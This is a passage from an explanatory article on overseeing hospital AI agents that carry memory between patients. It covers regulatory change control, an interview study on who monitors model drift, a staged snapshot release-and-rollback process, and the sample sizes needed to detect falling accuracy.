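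The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the US FDA and Health Canada jointly published *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). It recommends keeping planned changes within the device's original purpose and having ways to detect, reverse or stop a change that fails. It also recommends considering the cumulative effect of changes. The document doesn't mention memory, and each country decides for itself how to use such plans.

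In all three places, the cautious reading is that the manufacturer should treat a growing memory as a planned change to the device. The manufacturer would then need to describe what can enter the memory and provide evidence that each version still works.

### Who watches for drift

Someone in the hospital also has to notice when the agent gets worse. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people about this: ten clinical informaticists (specialists in hospital data systems), five legal or ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and 19 of the interviewees worked in the United States.

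Almost all of them knew that models get worse over time, and many could describe specific failures, but they usually had no regular way of finding these failures. A chief medical informatics officer at a large academic medical centre recalled that, about five years earlier, nobody there had monitored anything. The centre then started checking once a year. A computer scientist described a laboratory data system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the numbers made no sense.

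When Owens and colleagues asked who should be responsible, people tended to name someone else. A machine-learning researcher thought monitoring was not a researcher's job and hospital IT teams were already overwhelmed by old software. The researcher suggested creating a new, well-paid role. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every error to leaving a football team with only its goalkeeper. Another interviewee pointed out that individual nurses may each see a tool fail on one unusual patient without anyone connecting the cases. Staff turnover makes this worse, because the engineers who know a model best often leave for better-paid jobs.

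Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals benefit from not knowing about failures, since this can protect them from liability. The interviews don't establish that this is why hospitals neglect monitoring. Interviewees also mentioned staff shortages and fear of falling behind competitors, which could produce the same neglect. The sample is small, everyone in it did some academic research, and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts. Small community hospitals may well do less monitoring than the hospitals in the sample.

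The study covers AI tools in general, many of which stay the same for months. An agent with a memory would need more attention because it could change every week. One informaticist's proposal, based on US rules for medical laboratories, would suit such an agent well. Those rules require each laboratory to have a named director who is responsible for checking its tests locally, even those the FDA has already approved. A hospital could similarly appoint a director for the agent's memory, with the authority to stop a release.

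### From a proposed entry to a release

That director could follow seven steps:

1. **Silent running.** At first, the agent answers for every patient but only the project team sees the answers, as with the infection model at Michigan. Running each patient twice, with and without the memory, measures what the memory adds.
2. **Proposed entries.** After each confirmed diagnosis, the software writes a draft entry to a waiting list that the agent can't read.
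3. **Clinician review.** A doctor approves, edits or rejects each draft. Abbas and colleagues caution that reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, even when they are experts. The hospital could slip a few deliberately wrong drafts into the list to see how many the doctor catches.
4. **Snapshot test.** Staff save the approved entries as a numbered memory snapshot and run it on the fixed cases.
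5. **Release.** If the snapshot passes, it replaces the old one and stays unchanged until the next release.
6. **Subgroup monitoring.** Staff track accuracy separately for important diagnoses and groups of patients.
7. **Restoration.** If accuracy falls, staff put back the last good snapshot.

The snapshot test is quick because the diagnoses are already known. Suppose a new snapshot changes the agent's answer in 12 of the 600 fixed cases, correcting 3 answers and introducing 9 errors. Accuracy falls by exactly 1 percentage point, so the snapshot passes the draft plan's accuracy test. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this bad would happen about 7% of the time. Having a doctor read the 9 cases with new errors would be better than relying on the average.

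Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for comparing versions, the share of requests that lead to a different type of outcome:

D = probability that version t and version t + 1 choose different outcomes

The outcomes are types of response, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Abbas and colleagues note that the statistic misses changes in the content of an answer. If the agent used to answer "viral illness" and now answers "carbon monoxide poisoning", both count as answering and D stays at zero. A hospital should therefore also compare the diagnoses. In the example, they changed in 12 of 600 cases, or 2%.

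The fixed test cases have to come from patients who are not in the memory, or the agent could look up the answers. The hospital should also replace some of the cases regularly, because if staff write new memory entries to correct the mistakes they see in the test, the score will rise even if the agent is no better with new patients.

A snapshot should include the memory entries, the retrieval software and its weights, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Staff need to save these as a set and retest the set when any part changes. CASCADE's reranker keeps learning which cases to retrieve, so restoring only last month's cases would create a combination that nobody had tested. The same would happen if a vendor replaced the language model.

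Restoring a snapshot also removes the good entries added since it was taken. If one of 40 new entries caused the problem and its effect shows up on the fixed test cases, staff can find it in about six tests by testing half of the entries, then half of the suspect group, and so on. They can then restore the other 39, except any from patients whose data has since been deleted.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

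The fixed cases can't reveal a change that happens only among new patients, so the hospital still has to monitor live accuracy. This is slow for uncommon conditions. The number of cases needed to detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time if accuracy hasn't changed. The figure of 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 80%,

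n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases needed | At one case a day | At two cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 8 months | 10.5 years |
| 80% | 69 | 69 days | almost 3 years |
| 60% | 10 | 10 days | 5 months |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers. With 69 patients, the hospital would have to set the alarm at 12 mistakes to keep false alarms below 5%, and would then catch the fall only 75% of the time.

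During those 69 days, the agent would make about 14 mistakes instead of 7. If diagnoses took two weeks to confirm, the delay would be 83 days. A hospital that ran this test on 20 subtypes would expect one false alarm per round. Reducing the chance of any false alarm to about 5% would double the number of cases needed, to 139 for each subtype.

Methods designed for checking after every patient can often detect a large drop in performance sooner, but they help little with a subtype that appears twice a month. For such conditions, a doctor would have to read every mistake, because statistical evidence would take years to accumulate.

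### Fast learning and tested learning

The agent in the original example learned from the man's record at once, but under the seven steps it couldn't use the record until a release included it. Suppose review and testing take two days after each release's cut-off. With weekly releases, the record would reach the agent two to nine days after the correction, just in time for his neighbour. With a release every 30 days, it would arrive in time only if the man had come in during the last week before a cut-off, a chance of about 23%.

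More frequent releases make it harder to tell which one caused a problem. In the 69 days it takes to detect a fall in performance on one subtype, a hospital with weekly releases would put out about ten snapshots, and staff would have to check them all. With monthly releases, they would have only two or three to check.

*Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare*, a 2026 review that has not been peer reviewed, describes a design between immediate learning and scheduled releases. The agent loads one part of its memory as a fixed snapshot at the start of each session, and anything it writes takes effect in the next session. This keeps the agent consistent within a session, but nobody tests the new version before the next one starts.

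Abbas and colleagues suggest that the safest first response to new information may be to update a memory, observe how the system uses it, and change the model's weights only once the lesson has proved stable. This is more sensible than retraining immediately, but in a hospital the observation period already involves patients.

The wait for an entry could depend on the possible harm, like the threshold for approving a lesson. An entry suggesting a cheap, safe blood test could go through a faster check, while one that would stop the agent from considering a disease should always wait for the full test. The change control plan would have to describe both routes.

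Urgent information doesn't have to go through the agent. Once the blood test had confirmed the man's poisoning, staff could have warned the other doctors in the department that day and asked the gas company or the fire service to check the building, which would have protected his neighbour better than anything stored in the agent's memory.

### Use with real patients

No prospective trial (one that follows new patients as they arrive) appears to have tested a clinical agent whose memory carries lessons from one patient to another. No hospital is publicly known to use such an agent routinely. SEA, DxEvolve, MANANA and the other medical agents described above learned from stored records, published cases or simulations.

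The best available survey, *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare*, is consistent with this. It covers literature up to April 2026 and 23 representative clinical systems. It reports that virtually all deployed clinical language models start every session with no memory of earlier patients, and that fully realised agents with lasting memory "remain rare". Because it searched the literature and did not count hospitals, it could have missed vendors that use such memory without publishing about it.

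A product that "remembers" may only be storing simple facts and preferences. The review's design includes a store for facts about the hospital's record system and each clinician's preferences, such as how they like to communicate. Remembering that a doctor prefers short summaries is useful, but it isn't evidence that an agent can learn to diagnose patients.

A first trial could run the agent silently, as described above, with and without the memory. The agent's answers would put no patient at risk, and the trial would include the late feedback, missing diagnoses and real drift that the existing tests left out. If the memory helped, a second trial could show the answers to doctors and measure whether patients got the right treatment sooner.
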